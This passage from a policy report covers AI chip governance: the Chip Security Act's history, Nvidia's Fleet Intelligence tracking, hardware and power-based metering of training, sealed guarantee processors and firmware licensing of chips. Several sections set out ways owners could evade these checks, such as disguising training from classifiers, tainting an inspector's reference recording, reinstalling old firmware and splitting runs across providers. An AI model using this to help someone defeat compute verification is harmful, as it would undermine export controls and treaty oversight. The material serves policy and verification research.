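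A chip that failed the check would keep working. The bill requires verification and reporting, and Transformer noted in 2025 that it did not call for a kill switch, which lets someone stop a chip remotely. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip.

### How Congress loosened the text

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six other members. The eight sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats. In July the White House's AI Action Plan gave the idea some support by calling on the government to explore location features in AI chips.

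The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally required mechanisms that "implement location verification". By March 2026 the committee had relaxed that wording and the deadlines.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanism due | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| What it must do | Verify the chip's location | Allow reliable checks for diversion, as far as practicable |
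| Reporting rules due | 180 days | 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms due | 1 year | 2 years |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them, within 2 more years |

Rehman calculates that on the later timetable, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill became law, roughly as long as a design that needs new circuits might take anyway. The first deadline, by contrast, concerns techniques that already exist. Transformer reported that some critics called the 180-day limit unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. But timed questions probably need only new firmware, which IAPS thought could take as little as six months, so the original deadline was just about achievable if everything went well.

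Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The order of events is consistent with this but does not prove it. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main American trade group for chip makers, and the technology lobby TechNet wrote to the committee to complain of "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. An amendment dated 29 August, also published by the House Rules Committee, already allowed a year instead of 180 days.

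The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*, an online record of the bill's progress. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, had endorsed it a day earlier as a way to make export controls more effective. The committee voted on the looser text, so the result does not show how many members would have backed the original.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). MIT Technology Review reported in November that the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that senators might add.

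On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott had not previously signalled support for the measures.

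Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, expects three such measures to pass by the end of the year (*After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). Two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chip-making machines. The third is probably the Chip Security Act, but that will be certain only when Congress publishes the final defence bill, which Bloomberg expected within days.

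### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for large cloud companies to manage their GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia described the software at the time as "opt-in". *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free service that Nvidia also offers as an open-source project.

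The customer installs Nvidia's software on its own servers. The software collects telemetry, meaning routine readings on how the GPUs are running, and sends it to a central service. The customer can see its GPUs in different countries on one screen and spot those that are failing. The service also verifies each GPU's integrity cryptographically, a process called attestation. To locate the GPUs, it combines the telemetry with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The records can go to BIS when it audits a customer.

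The signature and the delay are the same kind of evidence that a landmark server collects, so Nvidia could verify the location of a chip in Malaysia only if it had a server nearby. The telemetry is the weakest evidence of location because it passes through a server that the chip's owner controls.

The owner could also remove the software, since a company with full control of a server can normally delete any program on it. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* that Nvidia has said Fleet Intelligence contains no kill switch, so a GPU without the software would presumably keep working. Nvidia would notice that the GPU had stopped reporting and would have to find out why.

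Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by the end of November 2026, a small part of the millions in use. It collects no evidence about unenrolled chips, including any that smugglers divert before they reach their declared buyer.

### Nvidia makes the tool compulsory for some customers

The 30 November requirement applies to "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPU capacity) based outside the United States. They will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia already required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

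Nvidia also said that it would keep visiting customers after delivery to check that chips were still in place. It created a chief compliance officer role, which will report to both Huang and the board. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the overhaul was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

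The announcement came a day before House lawmakers questioned Huang in private and three days before he testified in the Senate. Both hearings concerned Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and chips that may have reached China through the company.

Two weeks earlier the government had also given foreign buyers a reason to accept tracking. On 16 November BIS issued rules requiring an export licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. But he said his company would readily promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval.

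O'Gara and colleagues had predicted such a motive when they argued that better evidence about where chips go might keep markets open. One seller's hope is weak evidence for their argument, since BIS decides which licences to grant, but it shows that a customer can want tracking when the alternative is a slower sale or no sale.

The requirement depends on Nvidia's influence over its customers, which is limited. McGuire writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. A neocloud that buys its chips from other customers has less to lose by ignoring Nvidia's conditions.

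### Public doubts and private assurances

In March 2026 the SIA, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster gave MIT Technology Review a very different account of Nvidia's own opinion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said that the company's representatives never put anything in writing, but that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

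Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm this, so the account rests on one of the bill's sponsors, who benefits if people think the bill is workable. Other evidence supports it. Transformer reported in 2025 that Nvidia said its GPUs could already gather the necessary data. James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, pointed to Nvidia documents showing that the chips already contained the key a location check needs. A demonstration on the H100 had used ordinary Google Cloud servers as landmarks.

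The SIA and Nvidia's representatives may both have been sincere. The SIA speaks for many companies and was objecting to a legal duty with a deadline, while Nvidia's engineers would have been thinking about their own chips. "Untested" was also a reasonable description of how the check would fare against a determined smuggler, because most of the accuracy measurements came from computers whose operators were not trying to cheat. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, because the text that the House committee approved in March 2026 allowed audits as an alternative to pings, and companies routinely audit stock in foreign warehouses.

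Nvidia's public position changed a good deal over the following months as pressure on the company grew, although its method of locating a chip by delay stayed the same. When it launched Fleet Intelligence, it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. Huang's written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), describes the same tool as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, although in 2025 he had denied that there was any evidence of diversion.

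### Why a vendor might not want to know

The cost of the equipment is too small to explain Nvidia's reluctance. IAPS expected a landmark network to need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, according to Transformer, or at most $12.5 million a year. The institute had earlier assumed fewer and far cheaper servers, which explains much of the gap between its two cost estimates. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026 was $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, or about $12.5 million every 14 minutes.

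The effect on sales could be far larger. If tracking put off customers who account for 0.01% of Nvidia's sales, Nvidia would lose almost as much in one quarter as the network costs in a year. Some of the lost revenue would come from smugglers, because Nvidia is paid for a chip even if the buyer later diverts it. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, a little under 1% of Nvidia's current quarterly revenue. Losing those sales would be a small loss at present, because chips are scarce and Nvidia could sell most of them to someone else.

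The greater commercial worry is how honest foreign buyers will react. In August 2025, soon after the Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia declared that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A location check is neither, but a foreign government may not trust the distinction. The industry argues that such a government might turn to Huawei, which would defeat the American aim of having the world build its AI on American hardware. In 2025, however, Huawei's chips were well behind in both quality and supply, so buyers who wanted the best chips had few alternatives and had to accept conditions they disliked.

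A law requiring tracking would ease part of this problem because it would apply to both Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival. If Nvidia tracked its chips voluntarily, customers who objected could buy from AMD instead. By this reasoning, Nvidia should prefer a mandate to acting alone, unless it hoped to avoid tracking altogether. Lobbying may have made that seem realistic. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether Huang had been pressing senators to kill bipartisan bills on chip exports.

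Knowing where its chips are also creates legal risk for Nvidia. American export rules forbid a company to go ahead with a sale when it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Huang defended Nvidia in the Senate by saying he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. A defence based on what the company believed is easier to maintain when the company has little data. If Nvidia had a full record of locations, any chip that stopped reporting without explanation could later look like a warning it had ignored.

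The reporting rule in the Chip Security Act would largely remove this reason for staying ignorant, because a company would have to act on a missing confirmation whether or not it suspected anything. Fleet Intelligence is weaker as a company policy, because Nvidia decides who must use it and could relax the condition when attention moved elsewhere. McGuire sees the Megaspeed affair as an example of the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies.

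But not knowing where its chips were also caused Nvidia problems. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he could not or would not give a number. Investigators now want to work out which chips went to which data centres, and a location record would have shown them much of this. By late 2026 Nvidia had also endorsed the new BIS rules and asked Congress to give them a firmer legal basis. For Nvidia, a tracking tool it controls is preferable to stricter limits on what it can sell.

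### Security objections and replies

The main technical objection is that a location check would make chips easier to attack. In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that flaws in the feature could compromise the computers that depend on these chips, in the United States and in allied countries. Nvidia made a similar argument against kill switches in August 2025, saying they would give hackers a way in.

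The argument is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check that times a chip's reply. A kill switch shuts a chip down on command, so an attacker who learned to forge that command could shut down many machines. In a location check, the chip only signs a random number, something it can already do, and returns it to a landmark server. Supporters point out that this reveals neither the chip's exact position nor its data.

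Some risk remains, because the code that handles the questions could contain a mistake and the owner has to let outside messages reach a server that a firewall would otherwise protect. A data centre that cannot accept this could use the bill's audit option, if Commerce allowed it. A service like Fleet Intelligence adds another risk by gathering information about many companies' hardware in one place, which a thief could target. Nvidia evidently thinks these risks are manageable, since it calls the tool secure and is now making customers install it. That weakens the industry's general objection, though a badly designed mandate could still create problems that Nvidia's own software avoids.

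Opponents also doubt that location checks would reveal much. The industry letter of July 2025 predicted that the bill would impose costs "without achieving its stated goals". Transformer reported that smuggling typically happens in transit, often through a shell company that disappears after forwarding the chips. Chips smuggled this way may not connect to a landmark server before they reach China.

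Supporters can reply that BIS has very few investigators, and that a list of chips that never reported would give them a place to start. The strength of that reply depends on the mechanism Commerce chooses. If chips had to answer regular pings, a missing shipment could be discovered within days of its expected installation. If Commerce accepted an annual audit instead, a shell company would have most of a year to disappear.

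Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, argued in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the US government cares about keeping chips from China, and that it might soon stop caring. The decision that December to allow sales of the H200 to China seemed to support his view. The BIS rules of November 2026 and the bills now attached to the defence package suggest that Washington has since moved back towards restricting sales.

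According to Newsroom America, Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. If the chip itself enforced that licence, Nvidia's warnings about kill switches would apply to it far more directly than to a location check.

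## Counting what a chip computes

A location check shows where a chip is, but not how its owner uses it. Usage metering would provide some of that information. Researchers want metering to show that a training run stayed under an agreed size, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act, and that chips were used as declared. For example, a data centre's owner might say that its chips only do inference, which means running finished models to answer users' questions, while secretly using some of them to train a new model.

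Measuring the size of a training run requires adding up the computation done by thousands of chips. The pattern of work on one chip can be enough to recognise training, because training and inference use the hardware differently. Experiments in 2026 made a lot of progress on recognising training but much less on counting computation.

### From one chip's speed to a large training run

The revoked US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* Chips rarely sustain their peak rate during training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. An A100 that averaged 40% of its peak would do

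312 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.08 × 10<sup>19</sup>

operations a day. Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by that figure gives about 9.3 million chip-days, or 93 days for 100,000 chips. A single A100 would need about 25,000 years.

Chip-days are easier to establish than operations, because cloud companies already record them for billing, and they set an upper limit on the size of a run. An A100 running at its peak rate needs 3.7 million chip-days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 16-bit numbers, so a customer who used fewer cannot have crossed the threshold with those operations. On 8-bit integers, which the US order also counted, the A100's peak rate doubles and the minimum falls to under 1.9 million chip-days. A precise meter would therefore have to record the kind of numbers the chip worked on as well as how long it ran.

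### Adding up the counts

Each chip's count is far below the threshold, so a regulator has to know which chips worked on the same model. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could otherwise report only some of its chips. If a developer trains a model for a month in one data centre and continues in another, the total has to include both sites' counts, because the legal threshold applies to all the computation used to train the model.

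Chip-hours might be counted twice if a cloud company and its customer both report them, which would make a run look twice its real size. A cheat would want an undercount instead, and could get one by using one innocent job to explain the activity of two chips, leaving the second free for secret work. Signed records would prevent both errors if each record identified one chip, one period and one job, because an auditor could then reject duplicates.

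If the developer in the example splits its 100,000 chips equally among four cloud companies, each company runs 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a quarter of the US threshold, and has nothing to report. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call this compute structuring. They cite an argument that regulators could detect it, but only if each company can recognise training on its own machines. Someone would also have to link the four accounts to one customer, which is one purpose of the identity checks that some governments want cloud companies to carry out.

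Splitting a run used to make training much less efficient, because chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, but that loss is shrinking. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips. Twenty data centres of that size would match the example.

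The same study proposes compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what every chip did, inspectors check samples of it, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The unexplained share has to be small. If the owner of 100,000 A100s could not explain 10% of their time over a year, that time would be enough for about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the same 40% rate. The registry could be checked by running some of the declared jobs again and comparing the results. That would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak their secrets, which the study calls "a tall order".

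### Reading the chip's own counters

GPUs already produce many of the figures a meter would need. Performance counters are circuits that tally events inside a chip, and engineers use them to find out why a program runs slowly. On the H100 they cover arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat, because they were designed for debugging. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that anyone with full control of the server can reset the counters, suppress them or forge their readings.

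Detailed counters are also slow to read with existing tools. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring scheme that used Nvidia's developer software to read them and added 1,200% to 5,300% to running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. A purpose-built meter on the chip could presumably add less delay.

Coarser readings take almost no extra effort to collect, because data-centre software routinely records each GPU's power draw, temperature and memory use. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, can often identify the GPU's type of work from these readings. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has tested those classifiers against users who disguise their work.

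Rahman and Tajdari ran such a test on their own classifier. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of GPU, taking nine readings, one second apart, from the software that ships with every Nvidia GPU. The classifier told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. At that rate, in a data centre with 100,000 chips doing only inference, it would flag about 3,000 chips at any moment, so a regulator would have to wait for repeated flags before sending anyone to look.

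The pair then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. They tried 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip down, mimicking cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with inference. They tested each family on a classifier trained on all the others, to imitate a disguise that a regulator had never seen. The classifier did well on most families, and caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once, the case that matters for large models. It did worst when the evader had studied its internal workings, catching between 43% and 87%.

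Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, because the chip has to work out how to adjust the model as well as run it. This helps the regulator, since an evader can spread out or reduce the extra computation but cannot eliminate it.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A customer who rents chips cannot normally alter what the cloud company reads from them, so a cloud company could use such a classifier now. But an owner who controls the whole machine could send readings recorded during a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that metering an owner would require a protected path for the readings inside the chip, signatures made with a key in the hardware, and secure boot for the monitoring software. The H100 has some of these parts, but nobody has combined them into a meter.

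### Measuring the chip from outside

Inspectors who cannot trust a chip's own readings can try to infer its work from effects that are harder for the owner to fake. Monfared and colleagues designed a check for cases where neither the server nor the GPU's firmware can be trusted. An outside computer sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the GPU is busy with other work.

They built four kinds of puzzle, including a search for a number with a rare property, a long chain of calculations that the GPU can do only in sequence, and very large matrix multiplications, the arithmetic that dominates AI. They tested the first two on a T4, a small older GPU, and the matrix puzzle on an H100, with language models running alongside. Larger models generally delayed the answers more.

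The fourth puzzle tests memory. The outside computer first fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory, about three-quarters of the total, with random data. Then, at unpredictable moments up to two minutes apart, it asks questions that the GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still there. Across 550 tests, answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data sat in the server's ordinary memory. When the group ran a language model too large to share the GPU with the test data, some of the data no longer fit in the GPU's memory, and the delay revealed this.

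The other three puzzles ran continuously, and in ten-minute trials they raised power use and slowed the language models. The memory test had no noticeable effect on power use or speed, but it ties up most of the chip's memory, so it is better suited to confirming that a chip is idle than to metering one in heavy use. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often any of the tests would raise a false alarm or miss real work. Their check on which chip is answering identifies only the model of GPU, so another H100 could hold the data and reply. The puzzles also show only that something is competing for the chip, not how many operations it has done.

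Power is a more direct signal, since every operation uses energy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

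They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When they trained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the four. The hardest to catch adjusts only a small part of the model and hides those adjustments among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of those recordings, depending on the model, and at least 98% when they added a rule that looked for the brief dip in current as the model updates.

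The detector in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, learns what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work, which the inspector has to make on the owner's machine. When Kimpson added training data until it made up about 5% of the sample that sets the alarm level, the detector missed every part of one hidden run and raised no extra alarms. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and occasionally test the detector with hidden training of their own. Kimpson's model was also tiny by current standards, and a data centre serving many models would have far more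 permitted work to record.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines whether an inspector could also use power to count operations. The energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. The same power record could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at its peak rate in the declared number format. The 100,000 A100s in the example could do 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at their peak rate in 93 days, so the shares convert to operations as follows.

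| What limits the hidden work | Share of peak capacity | Hidden operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power record alone, worst case | 1.16 | 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Power record alone, schedule built to match the expected energy use | At least 0.41 | At least 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Power record plus every extra restriction they considered | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The worst case can exceed the whole capacity because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It also assumes that every unknown takes the value that most helps the cheat, which may not be possible in any real schedule. The extra restrictions include letting the inspector rerun the declared work under known conditions. Even with all these restrictions, the example site could hide a run above the EU threshold. The measurements come from a test on A100s, and extending them to 100,000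 chips assumes that the shares stay the same.

The same three researchers studied the power draw of whole data centres in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their detector found training hidden among inference, but the power records came from a mathematical model, not a working site.

Inspectors could also check network traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on every cable into and out of a data centre that record a short fingerprint of all the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint, so an owner would struggle to get the results of secret training out over the network. This is still a design, but the researchers expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. *Mechanisms to Verify International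 Agreements About AI Development* favours a blunter measure, which would connect chips in groups of, say, 128 and allow so little data in or out of each group that the groups could answer questions in text but not train a large model together.

The main advantage of outside signals over the chip's counters is that owners cannot rewrite what an inspector's own probe records. But owners have to let inspectors install and guard equipment in the building.

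### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would combine the detail of the chip's own readings with protection against tampering by the chip's owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the full design, in which a secure "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. Everything going into or out of the chip would pass through this processor, which could also see part of the chip's internal state and check the chip's location.

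The guarantee processor would count operations, sign the count and combine it with counts from other FlexHEG devices. A regulator could then receive a statement that training a particular model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, without learning the exact figure or anything else about the model. Because the devices would authenticate one another, they could also track which chips worked together, information that separate meters lack. The processor could also enforce rules, for example through a usage allowance that runs out unless someone renews it.

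The enclosure would have intrusion sensors that erase the device's secrets. To cheat, someone would need to get past the sensors, find a flaw in the processor's code, or corrupt the device before it left the factory. The designers want the code and hardware plans to be public, and the supply chain to be open to monitoring, so that rival states could look for hidden weaknesses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor needs reliable access to the chip's measurements, a trustworthy clock and enough speed to keep up. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would reduce performance, and that this processor is a single point of failure.

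Nobody has shown a working FlexHEG. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance features, plus another four years for enough buyers to replace their older chips. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The FlexHEG designers are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early ones may be less secure.

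Chip makers already have a commercial reason to improve some of the technology a usage meter would need, because cloud customers want confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation of chips on which confidential computing covers several GPUs at once, encrypting the links between them and attesting to the whole group. A meter could use those links to establish which chips were working together. Protection against physical attacks lags behind. Monfared and colleagues point to cheap, practical attacks on Nvidia's confidential computing, and say that Nvidia does not promise to stop advanced physical attacks.

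### Why the number of operations is a weak guide to danger

Even a perfect count would measure only the computation used in training, and developers can obtain a capable model without much of that computation being attributed to it. Ansari describes four ways to do this, drawn from earlier work on legal thresholds.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, often on a narrow subject. It can add a dangerous skill with few extra operations, while the original model's operations may appear on another company's account. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains much of the stronger one's ability, but a count of its training operations leaves out those used to train the stronger model. A developer can also train a model below the threshold and enlarge it afterwards.

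The last way is to do the computation when people use the model. A model that works on a hard problem for an hour can do better than the same model answering immediately. All of that extra work is inference, so neither a training threshold nor a classifier that detects training would catch it.

The legal thresholds also do not adjust automatically as algorithms improve. The EU can revise its figure, and some researchers have recommended raising it to 10<sup>26</sup>. This would spare more ordinary models from extra duties, but it would miss any model that reached a dangerous ability with less computation than that.

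Defenders of thresholds do not usually claim that the number of operations measures danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the size of a training run as a stand-in because the science of judging a model's safety is still immature, and says that agreements may later have to cover inference and fine-tuning. Regulators can still use a threshold as a first filter to choose which models to test. A threshold is much less suitable as the only rule in a treaty, because the parties would have a strong incentive to improve their models in ways the count misses.

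### Whether a treaty could rely on metering

The argument for metering in a treaty is that two rival states might both prefer to limit training, but neither will hold back without evidence that the other is doing the same. Ordinary inspections could provide that evidence only by exposing military and commercial secrets. The FlexHEG designers hope that a sealed processor could confirm that a state kept to the limit without revealing anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that many agreements are probably verifiable even if governments need them very soon, and that good verification methods could make governments more willing to sign.

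Ansari finds that the checks that treaties need most, including counting computation on the chip, are the least mature, while those ready today, such as billing records and coarse power monitoring, suit domestic regulation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* agrees on most of the engineering, including that most technical checks need years of work, but it expects inspectors with enough access to make up for much of the missing technology. The studies therefore disagree mainly about how much access a state would grant to its rival's inspectors.

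How precisely inspectors must measure computation depends on what a treaty forbids. If it allowed inference but no training at certain data centres, inspectors would only have to recognise training, which outside probes have done well on single GPUs. An alarm would not have to prove a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to ask questions but may have an innocent explanation. If the treaty allowed training up to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, inspectors would have to count operations, and nobody has yet built a counter that a rival state would have reason to trust.

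## Chips that stop without a renewed licence

A meter records how much a chip has computed, and a licence sets how much more it may compute. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets another from whoever holds the signing key. Representative Foster's planned bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and researchers have designed several ways for the chip to enforce such a rule.

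A remote stop command would fail against the owners most likely to need stopping. An owner controls every cable that reaches the chip and can block the command, and a smuggled chip may sit in a shielded room with no network at all. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which describes FlexHEG, the sealed second processor that could also count operations, concludes that withholding a renewal is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. The chip stops when no renewal arrives, so the owner gains nothing by blocking messages. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep pressed.

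The drawback is that honest owners depend on regular licence renewals. A lost connection, a mistake at the issuing office or a destroyed key stops a chip just as a deliberate decision would.

### A licence that firmware checks

Researchers call the basic scheme offline licensing, because the licence can reach the chip by email or on a memory stick. Kulp and colleagues at RAND described it in 2024, as did a separate group at CNAS. In April 2024, Petrie published the most detailed version for existing chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*.

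Petrie's licence is a small file that the regulator signs. It contains the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. His example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under eight days.

At start-up, after secure boot, the firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the signature matches the regulator's public key, that the identity number is the chip's own, and that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. If so, the firmware permanently records the serial number and adds the licence's allowance to a counter, which falls with every cycle. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it finds another valid licence.

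The RAND version, as Ansari describes it, slows a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, instead of stopping it. An honest owner could still use the machine to run diagnostics or fetch a new licence. A smuggler with 10,000 expired chips would have the equivalent of 100 working ones or less, since the chips would also have to coordinate.

Petrie's scheme counts clock cycles instead of arithmetic operations because he only wants to turn chips on or off. Every AI chip already counts cycles, and a chip with several clocks could compare them to detect tampering. Counting cycles avoids most of the difficulties of usage metering, but an idle chip uses up its allowance as fast as a busy one. Petrie expects the work to be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip does not have to tell one kind of work from another. He estimated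 three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, with deployment within a year.

His estimate depends on three features: a check on the firmware's signature, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie inferred from an Nvidia product document that the H100 has all three. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. An owner who reinstalled older firmware would escape the licence check as easily as a location check. If a single firmware release had a flaw, an owner could also exploit it indefinitely by never updating.

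The chip's permanent memory limits how often its licence can be renewed. To stop an owner using one licence twice, the chip has to record each use permanently, for example by blowing a microscopic fuse. Petrie thought an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each licence used up one of 100 fuses over a five-year life, a licence would have to last about 18 days on average. With 20 fuses it would have to last three months, and a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long. Restarts use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses the unused part of its licence whenever it is switched off.

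Petrie's alternative needs no record. At each start-up the chip generates a new random number, which the owner sends to the regulator to sign. An old licence fails because it carries the wrong number. This also prevents owners from stockpiling licences to keep their chips running after the regulator stops issuing them, but they need a response from the regulator at every restart.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, rates the firmware version as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance. An attacker with physical access to the chip could try to disturb the counter or the part that halts the chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, recommends similar firmware licences but concedes that they cannot give perfect security. These licences are meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work,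 so they would still be useful if a specialist needed several days to defeat the licence on each chip.

### Ten thousand small switches

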